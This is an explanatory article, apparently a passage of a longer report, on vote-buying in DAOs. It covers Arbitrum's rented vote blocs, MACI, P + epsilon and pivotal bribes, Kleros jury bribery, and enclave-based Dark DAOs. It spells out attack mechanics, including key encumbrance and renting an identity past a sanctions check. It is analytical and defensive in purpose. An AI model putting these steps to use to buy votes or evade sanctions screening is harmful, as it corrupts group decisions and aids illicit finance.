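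Olympus and Frax had a financial interest in the outcome, since they stood to recover more than twice what they offered. But other victims were repaid without buying any votes. An open market can therefore help people whom a majority has treated badly, if they have enough money to take part.

Colebrander and Nave suggest that vote-buying could also have protected Aave, a lending service, in 2023. Its advisers at the risk-analysis firm Gauntlet wanted to restrict loans backed by CRV because Curve's founder had borrowed heavily against the token. Voters refused until Curve was hacked and the danger became obvious. In theory, someone who believed Gauntlet could have bought enough votes to impose the restrictions sooner. But the founder had a much larger personal stake than the advisers, so he might well have outbid them.

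### Control without exposure

The main objection is that someone who rents votes doesn't bear the losses those votes can cause. Someone who buys $6.5 million of ARB to vote loses $65,000 if the decision lowers the token's price by 1%, while someone who rents the same votes for $10,000 loses only the rent. If the decision is worth $20,000 to the renter, he profits by $10,000, while the owner of the tokens loses $65,000 and every other ARB holder loses money too.

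A vote buyer might even want the token's price to fall. One delegate pointed out that a rival network could slow Arbitrum down by repeatedly voting against useful spending, even without swinging an election.

The owner may sell even though he still bears the loss, because he gets the rent whatever happens and may expect the bloc not to make a difference. Dennison, who works for the governance software company Tally, assumed that the large holder believed in Arbitrum but wanted some return on his tokens, and trusted the Security Council to prevent any real danger. Much the same reasoning would lead small holders to lock their Ether in the CarbonVote contract. This reasoning becomes less safe as more people follow it, because the bloc for sale grows.

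Colebrander and Nave call the result a "security deficit". DAOs often require a minimum number of votes for a decision to count, assuming that those votes represent people with money at risk. A buyer can now meet part of that requirement at a small fraction of the cost.

People at Arbitrum did not consider the immediate risk particularly high. They estimated that an attacker would need about 200 million ARB to pass a clearly malicious proposal against determined opposition. Vote markets and lenders together could supply about 75 million. Most yes-or-no proposals also pass by large margins, and bought votes can reverse a result only if they exceed the margin.

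Elections are more exposed to vote-buying because a bloc of votes only has to lift one candidate above the lowest-placed winner. In one example with eight candidates for five seats, a candidate with 0.16% of the vote rises to about 10% with LobbyFi's support and finishes fourth.

Renting votes also raises a question of fairness, because it lets a buyer gain votes after a contest has begun. Arbitrum counts the tokens each person held when a vote opened, so nobody can buy more ARB halfway through and vote with it, but LobbyFi's bloc already counts and can still be rented. Other delegates worried that people would see elected members as illegitimate if they seemed to have bought their positions. The Foundation shared this concern and said it would discourage the practice, but left the decision to the DAO.

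### What Arbitrum did about it

The committee purchase failed, but it led Arbitrum DAO to drop its rule that candidates in that election could give themselves no more than a third of their own votes. Entropy argued in the DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* that nobody could enforce this limit any longer, and the DAO agreed. A candidate could send money to a new address, buy votes anonymously and cast them all for himself. This put candidates who obeyed the rule at a disadvantage.

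AGV, Arbitrum's gaming investment fund, proposed a narrower safeguard for its 2026 council elections. If a candidate won only because of votes bought on a platform, the DAO would then vote on whether to confirm the result. The DAO would not have to judge the buyer's motives, but someone would still have to know that the sale took place.

Delegates in *DAO Discussion* also proposed limiting how many votes a bloc like LobbyFi's could give to one candidate. With a limit of 10 million votes, Schiarizzi would still have come fourth in the committee election, but with about 17 million votes. A service could probably get around the limit by splitting its delegations across several wallets.

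The most popular suggestion was to pay ARB holders for locking up their tokens, ideally while steering their votes towards active delegates. LobbyFi's suppliers actually earned only about 0.8% a year, so a modest reward might attract many of them. The reward would be less effective when a decision was valuable enough for buyers to offer much more.

### Votes that a buyer cannot check

Arbitrum already hides votes in elections until voting ends, then publishes them. Schiarizzi noted that nobody could confirm during the election that the purchased votes had gone to him. This only delays the check, since a buyer can make payment conditional on the published votes.

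The best-known defence, Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), keeps individual votes permanently secret. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed it in 2019. Each eligible voter registers a public key and signs her votes with the matching private key. A coordinator, who counts the votes, publishes a public key of his own. The voter encrypts her signed vote so that only the coordinator can read it, then posts it on the blockchain.

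She can also send an encrypted message that replaces her key with a new one. From then on the coordinator ignores any vote signed with the old key, but nobody else can see that he is doing so. After the deadline he decrypts the messages, counts the valid votes and publishes the totals, along with a zero-knowledge proof that he handled every message according to the rules. Anyone can check the proof.

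Suppose a buyer offers a voter money to choose candidate A. She can show him a message on the blockchain and prove that it contains a vote for A signed with her registered key. But if she replaced that key an hour earlier, the vote doesn't count. The message replacing the key looks like any other encrypted message, and she could have sent it from an account the buyer doesn't know about. Buying her private key doesn't help him either, because he can't tell whether it still works. She can appear to obey and still vote as she likes, as with the fake credentials that Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson designed for conventional elections.

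A contract like the one for CarbonVote could not get around this by casting votes itself, because it would need a private key, and everything stored in an ordinary smart contract is public.

Voters have to trust the coordinator with their privacy, because he can read every vote. If he worked with a buyer, he could tell the buyer which sellers had kept their word. He could also refuse to publish a result, though he can't invent votes or leave out valid ones without making the proof fail. Dividing his key among several people would mean that a buyer had to corrupt more than one of them, but it would make the count more complicated.

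MACI also assumes that each voter controls her key, and secret purchases through secure enclaves are designed to defeat that assumption. It protects small voters better than very large ones because the totals are public. If LobbyFi had taken the 5 ETH and voted for somebody else, Schiarizzi would have finished with about 7 million votes instead of 26 million. The buyer had paid for 19.3 million votes, so he could have told from the total alone that LobbyFi had cheated him.

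## Bribes that cost almost nothing when everyone accepts

The people who supplied LobbyFi with Arbitrum votes could accept a low price because they expected the result to be the same without them. In a close vote they might be wrong, so a voter who cares about the result has a reason to refuse. Two schemes overcome this by promising her a large payment in the one situation where she would otherwise regret taking the bribe. If everyone takes the bribe, that situation never occurs, and the briber keeps most or all of his money.

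The "P + epsilon" attack works on voters who only want to match the majority, and the briber owes the large payment if his side loses. A pivotal bribe works on voters who care who wins, and the briber owes the large payment if his side wins by a single vote.

### Insurance against losing

Some oracles ask many people to vote on a fact and pay those who vote with the majority. SchellingCoin, an early design, relied on each voter telling the truth because she expected the majority to do the same. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) described how to exploit the incentive to match the majority, and credited the attack to Andrew Miller.

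Suppose 101 voters each earn 10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. The right answer is "false", but an attacker wants "true" to win. He promises 11 to everyone who votes "true", payable only if "false" wins. (The 10 is the P in the name, and the extra 1 is the epsilon, a mathematician's word for a small amount.) A voter who expects "false" to win gets 11 for voting "true" and 10 for voting "false". If she expects "true" to win, she gets 10 for voting "true" and nothing for voting "false", so she votes "true" either way. If everyone reasons like this, "true" wins and the attacker owes nothing.

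A voter offered the bribe doesn't need to believe the attack will work, because the attacker bears the cost if it fails. The Ethereum Foundation's follow-up post, *Subjectivity Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), traces the weakness to the oracle's rules, which reward only agreement and cannot distinguish truth from lies.

The promise gives a voter no reason to prefer "true" if the other 100 voters split evenly, because her own vote then decides the majority and she earns 10 either way. So if 51 people vote "false" and earn 10 each, while 50 vote "true" and are promised 11 each by the attacker, nobody can gain by switching sides. The attacker then loses the vote and owes 550.

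Buterin considered a looser version, in which every voter picks "true" a little under half the time. He thought this would be unstable, because each voter would do better by picking "true" every time. Fixed roles would be more stable, but the voters would have to agree on who takes the lower payment, and all 51 would have to vote. The attacker could also break the arrangement by adding a small pivotal bribe, a payment of 1 to anyone whose vote for "true" is decisive.

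### Paying most for the decisive vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) starts with three neighbours voting on whether to sell a shared green to a developer on terrible terms. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes to get the sale approved.

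The same contract works on a larger electorate. Suppose there are 101 voters, each of whom gains 10 if "yes" wins and loses 10 if "no" wins. A briber wants "no". His contract pays each "no" voter 21 if her vote is pivotal and 1 if it isn't. What she should do depends on how many of the other 100 vote "no":

| Other "no" votes | Result | She votes "yes" | She votes "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | "Yes" wins either way | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
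| Exactly 50 | Her vote decides | 10 | −10 + 21 = 11 |
| More than 50 | "No" wins either way | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

Voting "no" leaves her 1 better off in every row, so she doesn't need to guess which row she is in. All 101 voters vote "no", nobody is pivotal, and the briber pays 101. Each voter ends up with −9 instead of the 10 she would have had without the contract. Together the voters lose 1,919, and the briber profits if the decision is worth more than 101 to him. If he offered each voter 0.01 instead of 1, he would pay only 1.01 in total, whereas a single voter with full control of the decision would have wanted at least 20.

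The offer of 21 matters even though he never pays it. The flat payment of 1 is enough to break up a unanimous "yes", because no single voter is decisive there and each gains by taking the money. But with only the flat payment, exactly 51 voters could hold out for "yes" while the other 50 took the bribe. Each of the 51 would refuse because selling her vote would earn her 1 and cost her 20. The offer of 21 removes that reason to hold out.

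A voter will ignore the offer of 21 if she doubts the briber can pay it. He would owe the most if exactly 51 people voted "no", because all 51 votes would be pivotal and he would have to pay 51 × 21 = 1,071. If he put only 101 into escrow, his offer would not be credible for a close vote. Dal Bó assumes that the briber can commit to paying, and suggests that a long-lived company might build a reputation for doing so. A smart contract holding 1,071 can make a stranger's offer credible, and returns 970 to him after a unanimous vote.

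The briber could have used the same 1,071 to buy 51 votes outright at 21 each. The pivotal clause saves him from spending the money, but he still needs to have it. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar price for changing a vote, which is twice the voter's stake in the result plus a small amount.

The briber could make the offer to only 52 voters and pay 52 instead of 101, but this would be risky. If one of the 52 forgot to vote or changed their mind, the remaining 51 would all be pivotal and he would owe 1,071.

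### Steering people towards a good outcome

In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004) study the same method for outsiders with good or selfish aims. The outsider can only promise money for particular outcomes and have people believe him. He can't change the rules of the game, forbid any choice or fine anyone. The k in the title is the amount he ends up paying.

In their example, two computer users each choose between a fast service and a slow one. A user alone on the fast service gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much, 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. Both would do better if they split up, but they may not manage that without help.

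The outsider promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast service, and promises the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user now does better on the fast service whether the second chooses fast (13 rather than 4) or slow (6 rather than 2). The second does better on the slow service whether the first chooses fast (4 rather than 3) or slow (12 rather than 6). They therefore choose different services, and the outsider pays neither of them.

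Monderer and Tennenholtz also give a formula for the lowest price of any outcome z in a game with finitely many choices:

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓ [Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(z)]

Here Uᵢ is what player i gets, x is any choice open to her, and z₋ᵢ means that everyone else sticks to z. The price is the sum of the most each player could gain by abandoning z on her own. It is zero exactly when z is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain this way.

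In the vote among 101 people, a unanimous "no" is an equilibrium even without a bribe, because one voter who switches to "yes" doesn't change the result. Its price is therefore zero, and the briber's 101 only guarantees that outcome. A unanimous "yes" is also an equilibrium, so a benefactor could secure it at the same cost.

Other good outcomes cost real money. Suppose two neighbours share a chore, and each would gain 5 by shirking while the other does the work. Someone who wants both to do their share has to pay 10 in total, because neither would keep it up unpaid. So whether these promises are cheap depends on whether people would stick with the outcome once they had reached it, and they may stick with a bad outcome but not a good one.

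The method needs a party that can observe what people did and whose promises they believe. A smart contract meets both conditions when the acts take place on the blockchain. *Game Implementation* (2022) treats the design of oracles as one case of the problem that Monderer and Tennenholtz posed.

### A trial with real bribes

Attackers have offered P + epsilon bribes to jurors on Kleros, a service that settles disputes online. Kleros draws juries at random from people who have deposited its token and rewards jurors who vote with the majority. In a pilot, jurors decided whether submitted images showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Attackers submitted images of cats and offered jurors bribes to vote "doge".

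Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that the early bribes were plain promises to share the winnings, and that few jurors took them. Later offers used smart contracts to guarantee a P + epsilon payment, which in theory almost every juror should have accepted. The attacker received only 24 of 122 votes in the final round of the largest case, and 33 of 163, or about 20%, across all rounds with a guaranteed bribe.

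The bribes did work in one case, on small juries. The attacker won two rounds, but a community member then appealed to a third round, in which no bribe was on offer, and the attacker lost 14–0.

In the largest case, the contract covered only the round that turned out to be the last. In rounds three to five, jurors couldn't be sure of qualifying for the bribe, and about 30% of votes went to the attacker. In the sixth round, jurors knew that no appeal was possible, so the bribe was certain. The attacker's share fell to 20%, although the incentives should have raised it.

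Kleros suggests several reasons for the refusals. Many jurors were enthusiasts who wanted the project to succeed. Others may not have bothered to work out why the offer was safe, or may have feared a trapdoor in the code. Kleros also questioned who would trust "an attackers' auditor". Several jurors said the bribe was too small, and one refused an epsilon of 1 but accepted 300.

This is reasonable evidence that people don't automatically take a bribe that seems costless in theory. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave with a lot of money at stake. The whole pool had only 49 addresses. Of the ten jurors who voted on bribed cases more than once, only two changed their answer, so the 163 votes reflect far fewer separate decisions. Kleros also has an interest in showing that its juries are hard to corrupt.

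### When someone bids for the other side

A rival can undo the pivotal contract in the 101-voter example by offering 2 for every "yes" vote. This makes "yes" better by 1 in every row of the table, where "no" had been better by 1. Everyone votes "yes", the rival pays 202, and the first briber pays nothing. The first briber can respond by raising his flat payment, which turns the contest into something like an ordinary auction, where the winner pays.

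The voters have the best reason to fund the rival offer, but the harm is spread across them, so no single voter would spend 202 to be 21 better off. Ten could split the cost and come out slightly ahead, if they could organise it in time.

Dal Bó agrees that near-free control disappears when rivals can bid freely, but argues that it can survive if entering the contest costs them even a little. He offers his result as one explanation of why American interest groups seem to get so much for their money, citing figures that put the benefits at roughly 10,000 times the spending. Such a ratio is consistent with pivotal bribes but doesn't show that anyone made them, since influence could be cheap for many other reasons.

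In a P + epsilon contest, the loser pays. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that a failed attack could therefore ruin the attacker, who may owe bribes to almost half the voters. An attacker who can't tell whether someone richer will oppose him may decide not to start. But the contest favours whoever has more capital to lock up, which may not be the honest side.

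Voters in such a contest would like to be on the losing side. Suppose the oracle pays 10 for matching the majority, one briber promises each of his voters 40 if they lose, and the other promises 20. The post suggests that voters would randomise, choosing each side in proportion to its bribe, so two-thirds would back the higher bidder. This doesn't quite work, because with two-thirds of 101 voters behind him, the higher bidder would almost certainly win, and his supporters would do better to switch and collect 20 instead of 10.

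Voters are indifferent between the two bribers only if the higher bidder wins about three times in four, which requires each voter to back him only about 53% of the time. The vote is therefore close even though one bribe is twice the other, and the losing briber has to pay nearly half the electorate.

A reply to the post compares this with *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*, a 1980s American takeover fight. Mesa offered Unocal's shareholders better terms for the first shares it bought, and Unocal responded by offering more for its own shares.

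### Voters who act together or have a conscience

Talking to each other doesn't help the 101 voters, because each still does better by voting "no" whatever the others say. They need a commitment of their own, such as a deposit that each forfeits by voting "no". If 51 of them each deposit 2, "yes" becomes the better choice for all 51 and wins. Anyone who votes "yes" gets the deposit back, so the group could set it at 100 as easily as 2 if its members had the money.

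Dal Bó argues more generally that voters who can enforce agreements among themselves can raise the price of influence as high as they like, and suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose. A smart contract could hold the deposits for voters who have no party. But the 50 who stay out also take the bribe and end up with 11, while those who sign get 10, so everyone would rather let somebody else sign.

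He also considers letting the committee change its voting rule after it has heard the offers. If "no" needed unanimous support to win, every voter could block it, and the briber would have to pay all 101 of them 21 each, or 2,121 in total. If any one voter can impose the unanimity rule, the briber can't avoid this cost. But such a rule gives each member a veto over everything, which would paralyse most committees.

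A voter's conscience also raises the price. If each voter needs an extra 5 to vote against her own judgement, whatever the result, the flat payment has to rise from 1 to 6, which raises the total from 101 to 606. If 30 voters refuse at any price and the rest accept the original offer, the briber still wins and pays only 71. If 50 refuse, he wins by one vote and owes 1,071. If 51 refuse, he loses and owes at most 50. An honest minority therefore protects the result only when it is close to a majority.

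Public voting allows pivotal bribes, but it also lets constituents punish a representative who votes badly. Dal Bó advises keeping votes secret unless constituents are well informed and put strong pressure on their representatives. In DAOs the pressure falls mainly on delegates, since an anonymous holder of a few tokens risks much less by taking a bribe. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, that most delegates are publicly known and could lose their reputation or face criminal charges for taking bribes.

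### What the briber has to know and lock up

The contract must be able to determine after the vote whether each voter was pivotal, though voters don't need to know this in advance. Dal Bó (2007), the published version of *Bribing Voters*, says a key condition is that the briber can reward decisive votes differently. If he can base payment only on how someone votes, or only on the result, he has to compensate a bare majority in full. In the example, this costs at least 51 × 20 = 1,020, about ten times what the pivotal contract costs.

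So secret ballots do a lot to stop this scheme. Dal Bó found that a briber could still succeed at almost no cost by making complicated offers based only on the vote totals. But voters would have to know about everyone's offers, and in a general election the briber would probably have to advertise them. One proposed way to reach enough voters without advertising to everyone else is a Dark DAO, which would buy votes secretly through secure hardware.

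The briber has much less need to know how strongly each voter cares. If he suspects that some would lose 200 from a "no" rather than 20, he can raise the pivotal payment from 21 to 201. He still pays 101 after a unanimous vote, but the escrow rises to 51 × 201 = 10,251.

A voter who can block the result alone is always pivotal, so the briber has to pay her in full. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (2024) finds a similar limit for bribes to blockchain operators, where universal acceptance is an approximate equilibrium if no single party is large enough to stop the attack. Spreading votes widely removes voters who can block a result alone. Austgen and colleagues conclude that the risk of systemic bribery grows as a DAO becomes more decentralised.

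A briber who already has the money can lock it up cheaply. At 5% annual interest, tying up 1,071 for a week costs about 1. Defenders of oracles have therefore tried to make the required sum very large. Buterin describes a proposal by Paul Sztorc in which voters put down deposits, and the losing side forfeits more of its deposits when the vote is closer. With deposits of 1,000, the P + epsilon attacker in the earlier example would have to promise each supporter 1,011 instead of 11. His maximum bill would rise from 550 to 50,550, but he would still pay nothing if he won.

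Kleros gives the losing jurors' deposits to the winners. If 100 jurors take the bribe and one refuses, and an appeal proves her right, she collects all 100 deposits. To outbid that possible gain, the attacker must promise every juror more than 100 deposits, so he has to lock up over 10,100 deposits for a panel of 101. The sum grows with the square of the panel's size, and each appeal brings in a larger panel. An attacker can avoid this by covering only the final round, as in the largest doge case, but then the jurors in earlier rounds have no guarantee.

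The reply that mentioned Unocal describes another use of appeals. If the winning voters share a fixed sum, they can profit by forcing further rounds in the hope that the attacker runs out of money. *Peer Prediction and Schelling-Point Oracles* (George, 2025), a talk at an Ethereum conference, explored another such defence, which gives weight to "surprisingly popular" answers, those that more people give than others predicted.

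None of these defences rules out an attacker with enough capital. Buterin thought people might accept this and assume nobody that rich would attack.

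## Dark DAOs: secret vote buying inside secure hardware

Anyone can see the votes that an open smart contract buys, so a briber's opponents can respond. A Dark DAO hides the purchase from them but still guarantees the deal for both buyer and seller. Hacking Distributed introduced the term in 2018 for a "decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely."

### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version, the seller runs the buyer's wallet program in a secure enclave on her own computer. Remote attestation proves to the buyer that she is running that exact program. She can use it much like any other wallet, but if she withdraws her coins, she loses the payment. When the vote is held, the wallet votes as the buyer instructs and will not sign a contradictory vote.

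The buyer's program also runs in an enclave, so sellers can check beforehand that it will pay them. It keeps a list of sellers who voted as agreed. After the vote, it removes any who moved their coins or changed their votes, then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list on the blockchain. Each remaining seller can use the fingerprint to prove that she is on the list and claim her money.

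To turn this into a Dark DAO, the buyers replace the single enclave with a network of enclaves that keep joint records. Outsiders can't see how many people have joined or how much money is behind the attack, and the buyers can even hide this from themselves. The network could recruit sellers until their combined coins reached a secret number, and only then start the attack. If too few people joined, nobody outside would learn of the attempt.

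The secrecy has other uses. If Bob expects to lose an election to Alice, he can set up a Dark DAO that buys votes for her and let people find out, to discredit her victory. A Dark DAO could also reward its members without a briber if they bet that a token's price will fall, vote together for something that makes it fall, and share the profit.

Someone could also use threats to make a voter install the same wallet. The attestation would then prove to the coercer that the voter had obeyed, which isn't possible with a secret ballot.

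In 2018 the main practical obstacle was that software for Intel's SGX enclaves needed a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to grant one for this purpose. Hacking Distributed also warned about flaws in the hardware and hidden backdoors in the wallet, but predicted that attacks on secure hardware would become much more expensive as the hardware improved.

### A prototype on Oasis Sapphire

Austgen and colleagues built a working Dark DAO in 2023 on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style smart contracts inside enclaves so that the contracts can keep secrets. Sapphire's operators supply the enclaves, so a briber only has to write a contract in the usual programming language and doesn't need to know much about secure hardware.

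The 2023 paper widens the definition of a Dark DAO to cover the misuse of any credential, such as a proof of identity, and sets three requirements:

- Opacity: nobody watching the blockchain can distinguish participants from other people who hold the same kind of credential, or count them.
- Fair exchange: once the seller commits, the buyer gets the agreed use of her credential and she gets her money.
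- Bounded scope: the seller gives up only that use and the ordinary transaction fees.

As with stolen keys, access alone is not enough, because the seller might revoke the credential before the buyer used it.

The prototype buys votes on Snapshot, a website where DAO members vote by sending signed messages, which saves them transaction fees. By late 2023 more than 28,000 groups had pages on it. Snapshot lets members change their votes until the poll closes, so a buyer needs some control over the seller's key. But if he got the key itself, he could also take her tokens. Key encumbrance gives him the one use he has paid for:

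1. The seller asks a wallet contract on Sapphire to create a private key. The key stays in the enclave, and she controls the wallet through a separate, ordinary account.
2. She uses the new address much as she would any other. When she wants to trade or send money, she asks the contract to sign the transaction, and it does.
3. She enrols the wallet in a policy for Snapshot messages. From then on, the contract won't sign a vote for her until she unlocks that particular proposal.
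4. Instead of unlocking the proposal, she can assign it to the Dark DAO contract. She then loses the ability to sign any vote on it.
5. The buyer can have the contract sign the vote he wants, and the seller collects her payment from money he has deposited.

Once the voter commits, she can't change her vote, so the contract can safely pay her immediately. The buyer never sees her key and can't use it for anything else. The voter can also assign different proposals to different Dark DAOs.

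The seller's four transactions on Sapphire cost about a third of a US cent in total at October 2023 prices:

| Transaction | Cost in US cents | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Create the encumbered account | 0.123 | Once |
| Enrol in the Snapshot policy | 0.075 | Once |
| Enter the Dark DAO | 0.086 | Each sale |
| Claim the bribe | 0.044 | Each sale |

The two contracts on the buyer's side cost about two cents to set up. These figures exclude the bribe and the Ethereum fee for moving DAO tokens to the new address, about $1.42 at the time. Even so, fees would hardly deter anyone from selling a vote worth more than a few dollars.

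### Votes signed in advance

The seller can still try to cheat by having a vote signed in advance. Before she enrols in the policy, the contract signs whatever she asks. If she expects to sell her vote in next month's election, she can have the contract sign a vote for Alice today. Next month she sells her vote to Alice's opponent, collects the money and submits the vote for Alice just before the poll closes.

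This is difficult on Snapshot because each ballot contains a fingerprint of the proposal, computed from details such as its exact text and creation time. The seller can't predict all of these, so she can't sign a valid ballot before the proposal exists. The buyer is safe as long as he only buys votes on proposals created after she enrolled.

If ballots are predictable, the policy has to apply from the moment the contract creates the key. The contract also can't accept a key that the seller made elsewhere, because she may have kept a copy.

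Another solution is for the contract to record every message it signs and reject her if she has already signed a conflicting vote. But the record has to be stored on the blockchain, so she would pay a fee for every signature, including those unrelated to voting.

### What an investigator could find out

Someone who wants to expose the sellers can pose as a buyer. He learns the address and number of votes of each person who sells to him, but he has to pay them, and his money encourages more people to sell. The votes he buys are no longer a danger to the DAO, and banning the addresses wouldn't achieve much because their owners can move the tokens to new ones.

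The bribes on offer are visible so that sellers can find them. They limit how much voting power the Dark DAO can have bought, but don't reveal how many people accepted. This uncertainty can do damage even if hardly anyone sold their vote. After a close vote, the losers could blame the Dark DAO, and nobody could easily show that it was too small to matter. Its organisers could also choose to prove that they controlled, say, 10% of the tokens, without naming any members.

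The technology itself leaks some information. Sapphire publishes the sender and recipient of every transaction. It also stores its encrypted data outside the enclaves, so an observer can see which records a contract reads but not what they contain. He might be able to match the timing of this activity with votes on Snapshot. Random delays would make matching harder, but Austgen and colleagues mostly leave such leaks out of their security claims.

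They also assume that Sapphire keeps processing the contract. Sapphire's operators can see which transactions are for the Dark DAO, so in principle they could agree to ignore those transactions. The network of private enclaves proposed in 2018 would avoid this risk, but somebody would have to build and maintain it.

Even a secret ballot may give little protection if the voter's key is encumbered. In MACI, for example, a contract that holds the key can be programmed not to sign the message that would secretly replace that key. Austgen and colleagues conclude that Dark DAOs effectively break all existing coercion-resistant voting schemes, because none was designed with key encumbrance in mind.

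This conclusion is strongest for systems where voters create their own keys. In the scheme by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, a voter could give the enclave a fake credential and keep the real one.

### Separating the vote from the token

Selling votes through the prototype takes some technical skill, because the seller has to set up an encumbered wallet and look for bribes. Austgen and colleagues therefore built a second version, Dark DAO Lite, in which most participants only have to buy a token.

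The new token, called a DD token, gives its holder ownership of one DAO token without the vote. To create DD tokens, a DAO token holder requests a new Ethereum address whose key the Dark DAO contract holds, and sends her tokens there. Anyone watching sees only an ordinary transfer to a new address. She then proves the deposit to the contract, which authorises her to issue the same number of DD tokens on Ethereum. Other people can buy these on an exchange without knowing anything about enclaves.

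The contract keeps the votes and auctions them. When the DAO opens a vote, any would-be briber can start an auction, and the highest bidder gets signed votes from every account in the pool. If the pool holds 1,000 tokens and the winner pays $200, each DD token earns 20 cents. A holder who wants to leave destroys her DD tokens and receives the same number of DAO tokens plus her share of the proceeds.

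Holders can always convert a DD token back into a DAO token, so it should never be worth much less than one. It is worth more to someone who doesn't vote, since she gets paid for votes she wasn't using. VOTECOIN, the token in the CarbonVote contract, had a similar appeal but committed every vote to one side of one poll. People who hold DD tokens sell their votes in every poll to whoever pays most, perhaps without knowing what the votes are for.

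At October 2023 prices, converting a batch of DAO tokens into DD tokens cost about $4.16 in Ethereum fees, and converting them back cost about $3.62. The fees don't depend on the number of tokens, so a specialist could convert a large batch and sell it to ordinary holders.

The convenience makes the scheme easier to watch. The number of DD tokens is public, so everyone can see roughly how many votes are for sale. When someone converts her tokens back, the contract has to pay her from one of its hidden addresses, which reveals that address. If the contract always paid out the newest deposit first, an investigator could uncover one address after another by repeatedly depositing and withdrawing a single token. The prototype instead pays out the oldest deposit first, and a compulsory delay on withdrawals would force the investigator to tie up more money.

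In the prototype, he can get the whole list of addresses more simply by starting an auction for an imaginary proposal, since the contract doesn't check that the proposal exists. Nobody else has a reason to bid, so he can win for very little and read the addresses from the votes he receives.

### When a briber needs thousands of sellers

If three large holders can decide a vote, a briber can simply talk to them and has no need for a Dark DAO. Austgen and colleagues propose a measure of how far a DAO is from this situation, called voting-bloc entropy. It groups together all the holders who want the same result in every vote, and puts everyone who hardly cares about the results into a group of their own. The measure then depends on the largest group:

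Voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(largest group's tokens ÷ all tokens)

Suppose 100 people hold one token each and no two of them agree on everything. The largest group has 1% of the tokens, so the entropy is about 6.6. If 50 of them stop caring, they form a group with half the tokens, and the entropy falls to 1. If those 50 then delegate their votes equally to five people with different views, the largest group has 10% and the entropy rises to about 3.3. By this measure, delegating votes to a few people can make a DAO less centralised.

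A briber who already has the largest group on his side has to buy only the votes it lacks. In a DAO with 1,000 tokens where a majority decides, he needs just over 100 more if that group has 400, and just over 450 if it has 50. For a briber from outside with no group, the paper estimates how many holders he must win over by dividing the votes he needs by the size of the largest group. This is only a rough guide, since the other groups may be much smaller.

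Wider distribution therefore forces a briber to buy votes from more people, but it may lower the price of each vote. Someone who holds 40% of the tokens can expect to affect the result, so she will want compensation for an outcome she dislikes. Four thousand people with 0.01% each hold as many tokens in total, but none of them expects to make a difference, so each may sell for very little. Pivotal bribes exploit the same weakness, and a Dark DAO would help a briber make enough of them.

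The paper offers this last step as an intuition, without proving it. In its formal model, the price of a vote depends on the voter's stake in the result, however unlikely she is to decide it. Elsewhere, the paper states that the cost of bribery rises with decentralisation. The two statements are compatible if that cost includes finding and managing thousands of sellers, which a Dark DAO would make cheaper.

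The model is also limited to yes-or-no votes, assumes that holdings don't change between votes, and treats each bribe as independent of the rest. Nobody can observe what voters really want, so an actual DAO would have to estimate its entropy from past votes.

In 2023 Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders controlled most DAOs. Partly for this reason, they published their code so that people could prepare defences. DAO treasuries then held more than $17 billion in total, so there was much to gain from controlling them. The Arbitrum vote market of 2025 fits their view fairly well, since one wallet supplied most of LobbyFi's votes and a buyer who wanted secrecy could have approached the wallet's owner privately.

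### Renting out accounts and identities

Some DAOs try to limit the power of large holders through quadratic voting, in which a holder's voting weight is the square root of their number of tokens. A holder with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. If they could spread the tokens over 64 accounts with 4 tokens each, each account would have a weight of 2, for a total of 128. In general, splitting tokens equally over n accounts multiplies their total weight by √n.

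DAOs can try to prevent this by checking that every account belongs to a different person. The holder would then have to give 4 tokens to each of 63 other people and trust them to vote as he wished and return the tokens. A Dark DAO removes the need for trust because it can encumber the recipients' keys to force them to do both. At the prototype's prices, sending the tokens out and back would have cost about $180 in Ethereum fees, plus whatever the 63 people charged.

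People can sell their identities in other settings too. A privacy pool is a group of cryptocurrency users who mix their transactions so that outsiders can't trace them. A pool may admit only people who can show that they aren't on a sanctions list. Austgen and colleagues describe how Alice, a member, could help Mallory, who can't join. Alice encumbers her address so that when Mallory's money arrives, Mallory controls 99% of it and Alice keeps 1%. If Mallory sends $10,000, Alice earns $100, and the pool appears to have dealt only with her.

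Researchers had studied how enclaves could be used to rent out accounts before the 2023 prototype. In 2018, Matetic and colleagues described DelegaTEE, a system that let people give others the use of their online accounts without revealing their passwords, whether or not the service allowed it. In TEEvil, Puddu and colleagues explored malicious versions of the idea, including selling votes in electronic elections.

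*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) extends key encumbrance from votes to everything an address holds. Its wallet lets several people rent, share or pool the assets at one address under rules that an enclave enforces. Blockchain systems usually assume that one person or organisation controls each private key, and the wallet breaks this assumption without leaving direct traces on the blockchain.

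One target is the soulbound token, which its owner can't transfer, so it can serve as a personal record such as a qualification or membership. The owner can still sell the use of the address that holds it. Working with Flashbots, a research and development organisation that works on Ethereum, the team demonstrated this on a real soulbound token. Similarly, an investor whose tokens are locked for a year to keep her committed to a project could sell her claim to them immediately.

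The paper includes a Dark DAO among the wallet's uses, and the team disclosed the risk to DAOs. But encumbrance can also serve honest groups. ConstitutionDAO raised money publicly to buy a copy of the US Constitution at auction, which seems to have helped a rival outbid it. With encumbered wallets, members could have committed their money without revealing the total. A privacy pool could also require members to keep a minimum balance for a certain time, which would make the pool more stable.

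### Proving that nobody else controls a key

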